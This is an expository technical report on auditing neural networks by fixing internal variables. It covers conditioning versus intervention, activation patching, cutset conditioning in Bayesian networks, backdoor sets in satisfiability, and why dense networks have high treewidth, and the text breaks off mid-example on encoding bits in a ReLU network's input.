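# Auditing neural networks by fixing a few internal variables

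## Audit questions and three ways to fix an internal variable

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. No engineer writes down the resulting rule, so anyone who wants to know how a trained network will behave has to examine it. Such an examination is an audit, and it should end in a definite claim, such as that a flight controller never issues a certain command, or that a language model produces a certain kind of answer less than once in a million prompts.

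Testing gives certainty about the inputs that the auditor tried but much less about the rest, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. Large networks have billions of weights, so a person can't feasibly read through the complete computation either. With some methods, auditors instead hold a few of the network's internal quantities fixed, in the hope that what remains is simple enough to analyse in full. This idea predates modern neural networks. Researchers on graphical models, which are diagrams of random variables and their dependencies, fix a small "cutset" of variables, solve the easy problem that remains, and repeat for every value of the cutset. In work on neural networks, "fix" can mean three different operations, and a conclusion that holds for one of them can be false for another.

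### The parts of a network

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a very short network as a running example: $H_1 = f_1(X)$, $H_2 = f_2(H_1)$, $Y = f_3(H_2)$. $X$ is the input, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the outputs of two internal layers, and $Y$ is the final output. The input determines everything after it, so the only randomness is in the choice of input. Every probability in an audit of such a network is therefore taken over some distribution of inputs.

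A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector, $z = Wx + b$, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of $z$. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU unit is either on or off, and in each state its output is a linear function of its input. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a given input, and the activation of a larger part of the network is a vector.

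Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token position. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that this vector is commonly pictured as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and later layers read from it. Within a layer, a small ordinary network works on each position separately, while attention heads carry information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for each position and adds the weighted mix of the positions' contents to the stream.

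Units and heads are convenient to fix because a programmer can address each one by number, but they seldom correspond to one property each. Mueller and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and so has no sensible label. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one property each. The strength of a feature is a weighted sum of many units' activations.

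A sparse autoencoder is a separate model commonly used to find features without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat a = b + \sum_i s_i d_i$, where each $d_i$ is the direction of one candidate feature. Training makes $\hat a$ resemble $a$ while keeping the list sparse. The match is imperfect, and no feature accounts for the remainder $a - \hat a$, so an auditor who fixes features has to decide what to do with it. In this report, "component" means anything an auditor can fix or replace, such as a unit, a head, a layer's output, or a feature.

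### Three audit questions

*Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on proving properties of networks, contains one that is small enough to audit by hand. It has an input $x_1$ between −1 and 1, an input $x_2$ between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\, 2x_1), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = -n_1 + n_2.$$

Suppose that an output of −0.5 or less is bad. **Does any permitted input cause it?** Yes, the input $(0.3, 0.7)$ gives the units activations of 0.6 and 0, and $y = -0.6$. More generally, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) defines a query by a region of inputs and a region of undesired outputs, and the problem is to decide whether any input in the first region produces an output in the second. One example is enough to prove that the answer is yes, but most of the difficulty is in proving that it is no, which requires an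 argument covering every input in the region. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), an exact answer is possible when the network and the conditions on inputs and outputs are all piecewise linear, as with ReLU units, but in practice tools often compute bounds that enclose the true output with some slack. If the slack extends into the undesired region, the bounds can't settle whether a bad output is possible.

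**How often does it happen?** This has no answer until somebody names a distribution of inputs. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ uniform over their ranges, a little geometry gives a probability of 23/64 for the bad output, about 36 per cent. With $x_1$ always negative the probability is zero, and the network is the same. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, write the general quantity as

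$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

where $M$ is the model, $\mathcal D$ the input distribution and $C$ a test that returns 1 for a bad output.

Random sampling works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Asiaee applies to experiments on network internals, about 18,400 independent runs are enough to estimate any failure probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. Wu and Hilton chose outputs of small language models with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling nearly always finds zero failures, which does not distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Even such small probabilities matter. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*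 that use on a very large scale makes an improbable failure eventually certain, and that a change in the inputs, malicious or accidental, can make it common.

**Which internal route produces it?** In the toy network, $n_2$ can only raise the output, so a bad output must come through $n_1$, and setting $n_1$ to zero prevents it on every input. Knowing the route helps predict how a network will behave on new inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a request. It may have relied on an internal representation of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. The refusals would be much more likely to generalise safely if the model relied on the representation of toxicity.

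Behaviour alone does not show how a network computes its output. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, a network adds three numbers perfectly. It may add the first two and then the third, or do something else entirely, and testing its sums cannot show which. There may also be no single explanation to find, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a more basic problem than any shortage of data. Suppose that two units carry the same information and the output needs only one of them. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour, so an experimenter who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The same paper collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

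### Conditioning, intervening and freezing

An even smaller network takes as input a random bit $x$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Two internal units copy the bit, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x$. The output copies the second unit, $y = h_2$, so nothing depends on $h_1$.

Conditioning means restricting attention to the inputs on which a variable takes a given value. An auditor who conditions on $h_1 = 1$ discards the runs in which $x$ was 0. In all the runs that remain $h_2$ is 1 as well, so

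$$P(y = 1 \mid h_1 = 1) = 1.$$

Intervening means setting the variable to a value from outside, whatever the input would have made it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the operation exactly: replace the rule that computes the variable with a constant, and leave every other rule alone. Here the rule $h_1 = x$ becomes $h_1 = 1$. The input is still a fair coin and $h_2$ still copies it, so

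$$P(y = 1 \mid do(h_1 = 1)) = \tfrac12,$$

where "do" is the usual notation for an intervention. Setting $h_2$ to 1 would have forced the output to 1 every time.

So $h_1$ predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off a real network's activations, and treat its success as evidence of mechanism. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that a probe can reveal correlated structure which the network never uses. A probe on $h_1$, for example, would predict $y$ without error. An intervention tests whether changing a variable changes the output. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that computes a truth value. On one input, a hidden unit has activation −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as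 false. Setting the unit to 1.34 on the same input changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true.

Conditioning has a virtue of its own, which is that its results add up. For any internal variable $h$ with a finite list of values,

$$P(\text{bad}) = \sum_v P(h = v)\, P(\text{bad} \mid h = v),$$

so an auditor who solves each case separately can assemble the overall failure rate. Interventions give no such guarantee. Change the output of the bit network so that $y = 1$ whenever $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ. The copies agree on every real input and $y$ is always 0. Set $h_1$ to either value, however, and $y$ becomes 1 half the time, because the intervention has created a state that no input can produce.

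Freezing means holding a variable at the value recorded on one particular input while other things change. If we run the original bit network on $x = 1$, keep $h_2$ at its value of 1 from that run, and switch the input to 0, the output stays at 1. Mechanically, this is an intervention with a recorded value, and researchers often use it to test a hypothesis about a route through the network. In the Stanford AI Lab example, the inputs 1, 3, 5 give 9 and the inputs 4, 5, 6 give 15. If the network begins by adding the first two numbers, some part of it should hold their sum, 9, during the second run. The experimenter copies the activation of the suspected part from the second run into the first. If the output changes from 9 to 14, which is the copied 9 plus the 5 from the first run, the part has behaved as the hypothesis predicts on this pair of inputs. Interpretability researchers call this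 procedure activation patching, or an interchange intervention.

A recorded value is realistic by itself, but inserting it into a different run may produce an unrealistic combination of activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining one coordinate from a point on the edge with the other coordinate from another edge point can give a point at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. The paper also tests three popular techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and finds that the altered activations depart from the natural distribution in each. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. Later layers may ignore the displacement, as the original bit network ignores $h_1$. But the displacement may also activate pathways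 that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the experiment can then appear to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

### One value or every value

In the two-unit ReLU network, we can fix each unit's state as on or off. Only three of the four combinations can occur, since $n_2$ is never on while $n_1$ is off. For the shares below, we again assume uniform inputs.

| State | Output | Share of inputs | Bad outputs within the state |
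|---|---|---|---|
| Both units off | $0$ | 1/2 | none |
| $n_1$ on, $n_2$ off | $-2x_1$ | 1/4 | 9/16 |
| Both units on | $-x_1 - x_2$ | 1/4 | 7/8 |

Within each state the output is a linear formula, the kind of simplification that fixing a variable is meant to provide. Working through all three states completely answers the first two audit questions. The weighted sum of the last column is the 23/64 from before. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the same procedure for larger networks. The verification program splits a ReLU whose state is still open into an on case and an off case, tightens the bounds in each, and keeps splitting until every case has an answer. With $k$ open units there can be up to $2^k$ cases.

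An auditor may instead study only the state that occurs at $(0.3, 0.7)$, with $n_1$ on and $n_2$ off. The formula $-2x_1$ is exact in that state. At $(0.3, 0.1)$ it predicts −0.6, a bad output, but the network returns −0.4 because $n_2$ is now on. Coverage is the share of inputs, or of internal cases, to which an audit's conclusion applies. Here it is a quarter of the inputs and a third of the cases, so an auditor reporting coverage should specify which is being counted.

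The value of partial coverage depends on the question. A single bad output shows that bad outputs exist, but proving that none exists requires checking every case. Partial coverage can still bound how often failures occur. If an auditor has covered a share $c$ of the inputs, by probability, and found no failures among them, the failure rate is at most $1 - c$. Someone who looked only at the state with both units off would find no failures in half the inputs, and could conclude only that the failure rate is at most 50 per cent. Claims about routes need coverage of the interventions as well as of the inputs. Asiaee therefore asks experimenters to declare a distribution for both, and gives the example of a test that swaps each internal variable of a proposed explanation, independently, with some probability. The test is much milder at a probability of 0.1 than at 0.5, and a good score at 0.1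 is no evidence of a good score at 0.5.

For every method in this family, the auditor therefore has to answer four questions. Which variables are fixed, and by which of the three operations? Which inputs and internal cases does the conclusion cover? What becomes simple as a result, and is it exactly or only approximately simple? How much work does the analysis take, given the work within each case and the number of cases?

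## Cutset conditioning in graphical models

Fixing a few variables works best in graphical models. There, the method conditions on every combination of the variables' values, and standard algorithms solve each remaining problem exactly. A user can calculate beforehand how much computation this will take.

The usual setting is a Bayesian network. This is a diagram with a node for each random variable and arrows that never lead back to where they started. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents, and each variable comes with a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Bidyuk and Dechter (2011), in *Cutset Sampling for Bayesian Networks*, write the joint probability of all the variables as the product of these tables:

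$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

For example, suppose that half of all days are stormy. Each of two sensors trips with probability 0.8 on a stormy day and 0.2 on a calm one, and an alarm sounds if either sensor trips. The network has arrows from the weather to both sensors and from both sensors to the alarm. If the weather is unknown, learning that the first sensor tripped raises the probability that the second did from 0.5 to 0.68, because a storm is now more likely. If the day is known to be stormy, that probability stays at 0.8 whether or not the first sensor tripped. The two sensors are conditionally independent given the weather. A missing arrow between two nodes always represents some independence of this kind, and efficient algorithms depend on these independences.

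### Variable elimination and treewidth

The most direct way to find a probability is to add up the joint probabilities of all the combinations that agree with it, but $n$ binary variables have $2^n$ combinations. Variable elimination removes one variable at a time instead, and multiplies only the tables that mention it. Removing the weather $w$ from the example leaves a table over the two sensors $b$ and $c$,

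$$g(b, c) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(b \mid w)\,P(c \mid w),$$

with the value 0.34 when the sensors agree (for each of the two ways they can) and 0.16 when they differ. The alarm stays silent only if neither sensor trips, so it sounds with probability 0.66.

The new table links the two sensors directly. In a large network, removing variables in a bad order can put dozens of them into one table, and a table over $k$ binary variables has $2^k$ entries. Two variables are neighbours if they appear in a table together. The treewidth $w$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed, under the best possible order. A simple chain has treewidth 1, and the alarm network has treewidth 2. With $N$ variables of at most $d$ values each, elimination takes time and memory of order $N \cdot d^{\,w+1}$. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every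 case.

Exact answers are especially easy to compute in networks that have no loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Each node passes its neighbours a short table summarising the evidence on its side, and these messages produce the answers in time proportional to the size of the network. The alarm network has a loop, from the weather through one sensor to the alarm and back through the other. Judea Pearl, who developed this message-passing scheme, warned that messages may circulate around a loop indefinitely without settling on the correct answer.

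### Solving one problem for each value of the cutset

One of the remedies that Pearl described in 1986 was to assume a value for a variable on the loop, solve the network as if that value were known, and repeat for every other value. In general, the user chooses a set of variables $C$, the cutset. For each combination of values $c$, the algorithm computes the answer $P(x \mid c, e)$, where $e$ is the evidence. It then combines the answers:

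$$P(x \mid e) = \sum_c P(x \mid c, e)\, P(c \mid e).$$

Suppose that the alarm has sounded, and a technician wants to know whether the first sensor tripped. With the weather as the cutset there are two cases. On a stormy day the alarm sounds with probability 0.96, so the first sensor tripped with probability 0.8/0.96 = 5/6. On a calm day the alarm sounds with probability 0.36, and the answer is 0.2/0.36 = 5/9. The weights must also take the alarm into account. Storms and calm days were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a storm is now 0.96/(0.96 + 0.36) = 8/11, and

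$$\tfrac{8}{11} \cdot \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{3}{11} \cdot \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{25}{33} \approx 0.76.$$

Weighting the two cases equally would have given 0.69. The correct weights don't require a separate calculation, because solving each case also gives the probability of its evidence.

A set of variables that breaks every loop in this way is a loop cutset. The weather or either sensor is a loop cutset here, but the alarm is not. Both of the loop's arrows at the alarm point into it, and knowing that it sounded makes the sensors depend on each other, because if one did not trip, the other must have. For every loop, a loop cutset must therefore contain at least one variable on the loop that does not have two of the loop's arrows pointing into it.

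This procedure is still conditioning, although on the diagram it resembles an intervention. *Conditioning Algorithms for Exact and Approximate Inference in Causal Networks* (Darwiche, 2013) describes how the algorithm removes the arrows that leave the fixed variable and writes its value into the tables of its children. The algorithm also keeps the value as evidence about the variable's own causes, so the probabilities from the separate cases still sum to the overall probability.

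Breaking every loop may take more variables than anyone can enumerate, and it is often unnecessary. A $w$-cutset is a set whose fixing leaves a network of treewidth $w$, which elimination can then solve. The total time is of order

$$d^{\,|C|} \cdot N \cdot d^{\,w+1},$$

which is exponential in $|C| + w$. The memory is exponential only in $w$, because the algorithm can solve the cases one after another and reuse the space.

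A network of 40 binary variables has $2^{40}$ joint states, about 1.1 trillion. If fixing a cutset of 5 variables leaves treewidth 2, there are $2^5 = 32$ cases to solve, one for each assignment to the cutset. Each case needs about $40 \times 2^3 = 320$ table entries, for a total of about 10,240.

That comparison makes conditioning look better than it is, since elimination doesn't go through the joint states either. Adding the 5 cutset variables to every table of the remaining problem turns it into an elimination of the whole network. The treewidth is therefore at most 7, and elimination computes about $40 \times 2^8 = 10{,}240$ entries, the same number as conditioning. By these bounds, elimination in the best order is never slower than conditioning. The advantage of conditioning is that it uses less memory, storing 320 entries at a time instead of as many as 10,240. But it can be much slower.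 One of the medical networks that Bidyuk and Dechter use has 422 variables, a treewidth of 22 and a loop cutset of 47 variables. Plain conditioning would have to solve $2^{47}$ cases, about 140 trillion, while exact elimination took about 50 minutes.

### Repeated and unnecessary cases

A full enumeration repeats much of its work. Darwiche gives an example with a cutset of ten binary variables, which gives 1,024 cases. One message in the network depends on only five of these variables, called its relevant cutset, so it needs to be computed only 32 times, and the other 992 computations are redundant. An algorithm can avoid them by storing each message with the values of its relevant cutset and reusing it when those values recur.

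Local cutsets save more. In the same network, fixing a single cutset variable is enough to separate the part above the variable of interest from the part below it. The upper part then has five cutset variables left and the lower part four. Because the two parts no longer affect each other, their cases add instead of multiplying, and

$$2\,(2^5 + 2^4) = 96$$

conditioned networks replace the 1,024. Darwiche combines the two ideas in an algorithm whose cost grows linearly with the length of a chain of diamond-shaped loops, where ordinary cutset conditioning grows exponentially. Any method that fixes internal variables can benefit from the same observation. The total number of cases matters less if the fixed variables include a separating set, since the parts on either side of it can then be solved alone.

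Other savings don't appear in the diagram at all, because an independence may hold for some values of a variable and not for others. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, call $X$ and $Y$ contextually independent given $Z$ and the context $c$ if

$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c),$$

where $c$ is one particular assignment to some other variables. In their example, a variable $X$ has three binary parents, $U$, $V$ and $W$. When $U$ is true, $V$ and $W$ have no influence on $X$. An ordinary cutset of all three parents needs eight cases. But setting $U$ to true already removes the influence of the other two, and with it the loops that run through them, so that half of the enumeration shrinks from four cases to one and the total from eight to five. The resulting cutset is a tree, in which the choice of the next variable to fix depends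 on the values so far. Boutilier and colleagues propose a heuristic for building such trees but do not report tests of it. Neural networks have something similar in their ReLU units, since a unit that is off returns zero whatever its exact input.

A user can also leave out cases deliberately. Darwiche's second algorithm makes a simplifying assumption $a$, for instance that some improbable values never occur, and computes $P(x \wedge a)$ in the simpler network. The true probability then satisfies

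$$P(x \wedge a) \le P(x) \le P(x \wedge a) + P(\neg a),$$

so the error is at most the probability of the cases left out. This is the same reasoning that bounds a failure rate by the share of inputs outside an audit's coverage. Darwiche tried the algorithm on a 60-node model of a civilian evacuation. For one plan, the loosest setting showed in two seconds that the evacuation would fail with a probability of at least 0.81. A stricter setting raised the bound to 0.95 in the same time, and the strictest to 0.99 in five seconds. Here a few probable cases carried almost all the weight, but when the probability is spread evenly over many cases, a bound of this kind will be loose unless the algorithm solves most of them.

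### Sampling the cutset

When there are too many cases to enumerate, sampling can replace the sum over cutset values. Bidyuk and Dechter draw values $c^{(1)}, \dots, c^{(T)}$ for the cutset, solve the rest of the network exactly for each of them, and average the answers:

$$\hat P(x \mid e) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(x \mid c^{(t)}, e).$$

Ordinary sampling would draw every variable and count how often $x$ occurs. To see why the new estimate is better, let $f$ be 1 when $x$ occurs and 0 otherwise. The variance of $f$ splits into two parts,

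$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f \mid C]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid C)\big].$$

Cutset sampling keeps only the first of the two parts of ordinary sampling's variance, because exact inference has already averaged over everything outside the cutset. The second part is never negative, so each cutset sample is at least as informative as an ordinary one. Statisticians call this the Rao-Blackwell principle.

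In the alarm example, an ordinary sample records whether the first sensor tripped, and its variance is 25/33 × 8/33, about 0.184. A sample of the weather alone contributes either 5/6 or 5/9, with a variance of about 0.0153. The first variance is exactly 12 times the second, so with independent samples the technician would need one-twelfth as many weather samples for the same accuracy.

In practice the samples are not independent. Bidyuk and Dechter use Gibbs sampling, which starts from arbitrary values and redraws one variable at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others. Standard Gibbs sampling does this for every unobserved variable, and each step takes little computation. The cutset version redraws only the cutset variables but must run exact inference at each step, so whether it is more efficient overall depends on the width that remains once the cutset is fixed.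 That width varies a good deal across their benchmarks. The four whose names begin with "cpcs" are medical networks that link diseases to findings.

| Network | Variables to sample, standard Gibbs | Variables to sample, loop cutset | Width left by the loop cutset | Samples per second, standard Gibbs | Samples per second, loop cutset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cpcs54 | 51 | 16 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
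| cpcs179 | 162 | 8 | 7 | 1,500 | 400 |
| cpcs360b | 345 | 26 | 3 | 400 | 600 |
| cpcs422b | 392 | 47 | 14 | 300 | 4 |
| 15 × 30 grid | 410 | 169 | 2 | 2,000 | 500 |

On cpcs179, cutset sampling brought the mean squared error below 0.0001, while standard Gibbs sampling stayed at around 0.01 in the same time. On cpcs360b, cutset sampling was even faster per sample because it had few variables to redraw.

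Sampling with a loop cutset worked badly on cpcs422b, producing only four samples per second. The cutset's 47 variables break every loop, but some variables still have many parents, and their tables grow exponentially with the number of parents. A 2-cutset for the same network has 65 variables but leaves easier problems to solve. Sampling with it produced 200 samples per second and was far more accurate than standard Gibbs sampling. Cutset sampling had no advantage on the grid, where breaking the loops takes 169 of the 410 variables. Standard Gibbs sampling was about as accurate there as the best cutset method.

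Bidyuk and Dechter also tested networks with deterministic rules, such as error-correcting codes in which some bits are the parity of others. Standard Gibbs sampling does not converge on these networks because it changes one bit at a time, and a change that violates a rule has probability zero. Sampling only the code bits and handling the parity bits with exact inference solved the problem.

### Choosing which variables to fix

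Finding a smallest $w$-cutset is NP-hard, so programs use rules of thumb. A common one for loop cutsets is to choose variables with few values and many outgoing arrows, because fixing them cuts many links for each case it adds. Boutilier and colleagues adapt this rule to context-specific independence. Another option is to learn a model with a convenient cutset built in, such as a cutset network.

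More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to make the choice. In *Learning to Condition*, Malhotra, Rahman and colleagues (2025) do this for a different problem from the one considered so far. They want to find the single most probable assignment to all the unobserved variables given the evidence. To collect training data, they solve many such problems with an existing solver, then fix individual variables to each of their values and record how the solver's work changes. From these data the neural network learns to give two scores to each pair of a variable and a value. The first estimates whether the value belongs to the most probable assignment, and the second estimates how much fixing the variable to that value would simplify the search. In the basic version, a program keeps only the pairs with a high enough first score, fixes the one with the best second score, and repeats.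 The solver then solves the remaining problem.

Malhotra and colleagues tested this on 14 models of high treewidth with 90 to 1,444 variables, using four numbers of fixed variables and three time limits for each model. In 165 of the 168 combinations, the solver found better assignments on average with the learned choices than without conditioning. Fixing the most connected variables first gave better assignments than no conditioning in 40 combinations. With a time limit of 30 seconds and a fifth of the variables fixed, the learned choices improved the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the assignment's probability) by 0.2 to 72 per cent, depending on the model.

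These gains are large, but the method no longer tries every value of the selected variables, as cutset conditioning does. It fixes each one to a single value and the solver never examines the alternatives, so one wrong choice rules out the true optimum. The comparison was also with a solver working under a time limit, so it shows that the learned choices lead to better answers in the time available. That is useful to someone who needs a good assignment quickly, but not to someone who needs a proof that no better assignment exists, or a probability, which requires summing over every value of the cutset. Malhotra and colleagues also use the scores in a branch-and-bound search, which returns to the alternatives and can therefore still guarantee an optimal answer.

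### Backdoor sets in logical problems

Computer scientists found a similar structure in satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The worst cases are intractable, yet by the early 2000s programs were solving practical formulas with up to a million variables. Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity*, attributed this to small sets of variables that, once fixed, make the rest of the problem easy to solve.

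A backdoor is defined relative to a fast procedure that either solves a formula or gives no answer. It is a set of variables for which at least one assignment leaves a formula for which the procedure can find a satisfying assignment. In a strong backdoor, every assignment leaves a formula that the procedure can show to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable. An ordinary backdoor is enough to show that a solution exists, but a strong one can also show that there is none.

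Williams and colleagues looked for backdoors by recording which variables a solver had set by the time its simplification steps could solve the rest of the formula. A logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables had a backdoor of 12 variables, and a circuit problem with 8,704 variables had a backdoor of 53. Both formulas were satisfiable and the backdoors were ordinary ones, so we can't infer from these figures how small strong backdoors are.

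A small backdoor also doesn't help much until somebody finds it. Twelve variables have only 4,096 assignments, but there are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783. Williams and colleagues prove that searching through the subsets systematically can still be faster than trying every assignment to all the variables if the backdoor is a small enough fraction of them. They think successful solvers come closer to using a good heuristic for choosing variables, which leads the search to the backdoor.

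A strong backdoor can be far smaller than any cutset. According to *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (Gaspers, 2012), a single variable can be a strong backdoor even when a formula's treewidth and smallest cycle cutset are arbitrarily large. One example is a square grid of variables with one extra variable $x$. Every horizontal pair of neighbours $a, b$ has the condition "$x$ or $a$ or $b$", and every vertical pair has the condition "not $x$ or $a$ or $b$". Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the horizontal conditions and leaves separate columns, while setting it to false leaves separate rows. Both cases are trivial, although the treewidth of the full grid grows with its side. As with context-specific independence, each value of $x$ removes different links, which a measure based only on the diagram can't capture. High treewidth is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't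 prove that fixing a few variables will fail.

### What the method requires

Cutset conditioning needs a sparse graph, unless the tables have special structure of this kind. If every pair of 1,000 variables interacts, the treewidth is 999, and fixing five variables only reduces it to 994. Ordinary neural networks also have a very high treewidth, because each unit typically receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

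Cutset conditioning also needs variables with few values. Five binary variables have 32 combinations, but five 16-bit numbers have up to $2^{80}$, about $10^{24}$. A continuous variable has infinitely many values, so an analyst can't try them all. The analyst can group the values into ranges, but the problem within each range may no longer be simple.

Finally, cutset conditioning requires a known distribution. The tables of a Bayesian network supply both the answer within each case and the case's weight $P(c \mid e)$, so if the tables are wrong, exact inference will return the wrong probability. An auditor of a neural network can read the exact rule for every unit, but usually has no such description of the inputs the network will receive.

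## Why a neural network is a hard graphical model

An auditor can redraw any feedforward neural network as a Bayesian network. Cutset conditioning would then give exact answers, but at ordinary widths the dense connections between layers produce far too many cases to solve. Very narrow networks have only a few variables per layer, but they are also hard in the worst case because a single real number can store as much information as thousands of binary variables.

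### Drawing a network as a Bayesian network

Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, define a neural network as a directed graph without cycles, in which each unit applies a function to the values of the units with arrows into it. This is already the diagram of a Bayesian network, and only the tables are missing. The inputs get whatever distribution the auditor has chosen. Each unit gets a table of zeros and ones:

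$$P(h \mid \text{parents}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = f(\text{parents}), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The product of all the tables is the joint distribution. It gives probability zero to any combination of activations that no input produces. The failure rate is the probability of a bad value at the output node. If every permitted input has nonzero probability, proving that no bad output exists means proving that the failure rate is exactly zero.

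Suppose for now that every unit outputs 0 or 1, since a real-valued unit would need an infinite table. Suppose also that the inputs are independent. Dependencies between real inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, would add arrows to the diagram, which can only make the problem harder by the measures that follow.

### Cutset size and treewidth of dense layers

Take two layers of $n$ units, with an arrow from every unit in the first to every unit in the second. Any two first-layer units $a_1, a_2$ and any two second-layer units $b_1, b_2$ form a loop:

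$$a_1 \to b_1 \leftarrow a_2 \to b_2 \leftarrow a_1.$$

The loop's arrows at $b_1$ and $b_2$ all point into those variables, so fixing either one doesn't break the loop. The cutset must therefore contain $a_1$ or $a_2$. The same holds for every pair of first-layer units, so at most one can stay free, and a loop cutset needs at least $n - 1$ variables. Fixing $n - 1$ first-layer units is also enough, because the one left free forms no loops with the second layer.

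In a network of $L$ such layers, the argument applies to every layer except the last, so the smallest loop cutset has $(L-1)(n-1)$ variables. For 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is 126,945 variables. By comparison, the medical network had a loop cutset of 47 variables, and plain conditioning on it would have needed 140 trillion cases.

Variable elimination is no more practical. Each unit's table mentions the unit and its $n$ parents, so these $n + 1$ variables are all neighbours. Whichever of them the algorithm removes first has at least $n$ neighbours, so the treewidth is at least $n$. With three or more layers, this bound rises to $2n - 1$ because the $2n$ units in the first two layers are all neighbours. Units in the same layer share children in the next layer, and each first-layer unit is a parent of every second-layer unit. At 4,096 units per layer, elimination would have to build a table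 with $2^{8192}$ entries.

A unit mostly computes a weighted sum, which a program can add up one term at a time, so we could replace each unit with a chain of small additions. Every table would then be small, but the treewidth would still be at least $n$. This is because merging linked variables never increases treewidth, and merging each chain back into one variable restores the two fully connected layers, whose treewidth is $n$ even without the links between parents.

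Gibbs sampling gets stuck on a neural network, as it does on error-correcting codes, because changing a single unit nearly always breaks the rule that computes its value.

### A whole layer as a separating set

Any layer of a plain feedforward network is a separating set. Each layer depends only on the one before it, so fixing the full state of one layer makes the earlier and later layers independent. But a layer of 4,096 on/off units has $2^{4096}$ possible states, about $10^{1233}$. Most of these never occur on any input, but the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones do.

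Skip connections make the separating set larger. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the outputs of earlier layers past each new layer, so a layer's own output doesn't separate earlier layers from later ones. The stream after a given layer holds everything that later layers can read at one token position. Attention heads in those later layers also read from other positions, so the separating set has to include the stream at all of them. With 1,000 tokens and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, the set contains about 4.1 million numbers. In many language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, but this doesn't reduce the set for a prediction made at the end of the text.

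### Why narrow networks can still be hard

A network can be hard even when it is very narrow and these measures are low. If every layer has four units, the treewidth is at most 7, and four variables separate the earlier layers from the later ones, however deep the network is. With on/off units, there would be only 16 states per layer to check. But ReLU units output real numbers, so there is no longer a short list of values to check for the separating set.

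*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) studies whether any input makes a ReLU network's output exactly zero. The networks have a single input between 0 and 1, a fixed width (the number of units per layer) and any number of layers. The paper considers two versions of the problem, one that allows any input in the interval and one that allows only a finite set of "encoded" inputs, each of which stands for a list of bits.

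| Width | Encoded inputs only | All inputs in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, each layer applies a function that never changes direction, so the whole network's function doesn't either. A network with $L$ hidden layers has at most $2L + 2$ linear pieces, and the inputs with output zero form a single interval, which is quick to compute. With two units, a layer can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half by sending both ends to 0 and the middle to 1. Each further fold doubles the number of pieces, so 50 layers can produce $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. A large number of pieces doesn't prove that the problem is hard, and Bournez and colleagues only conjecture that it is NP-hard at width 2.

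For width 3 they show how to store an entire list of bits in the input. A 1 becomes the base-4 digit 1, and a 0 becomes the digit 3. The bits 1, 0, 1 give the digits 1, 3, 1, which stand for

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} = \tfrac{29}{64} = 0.453125.$$

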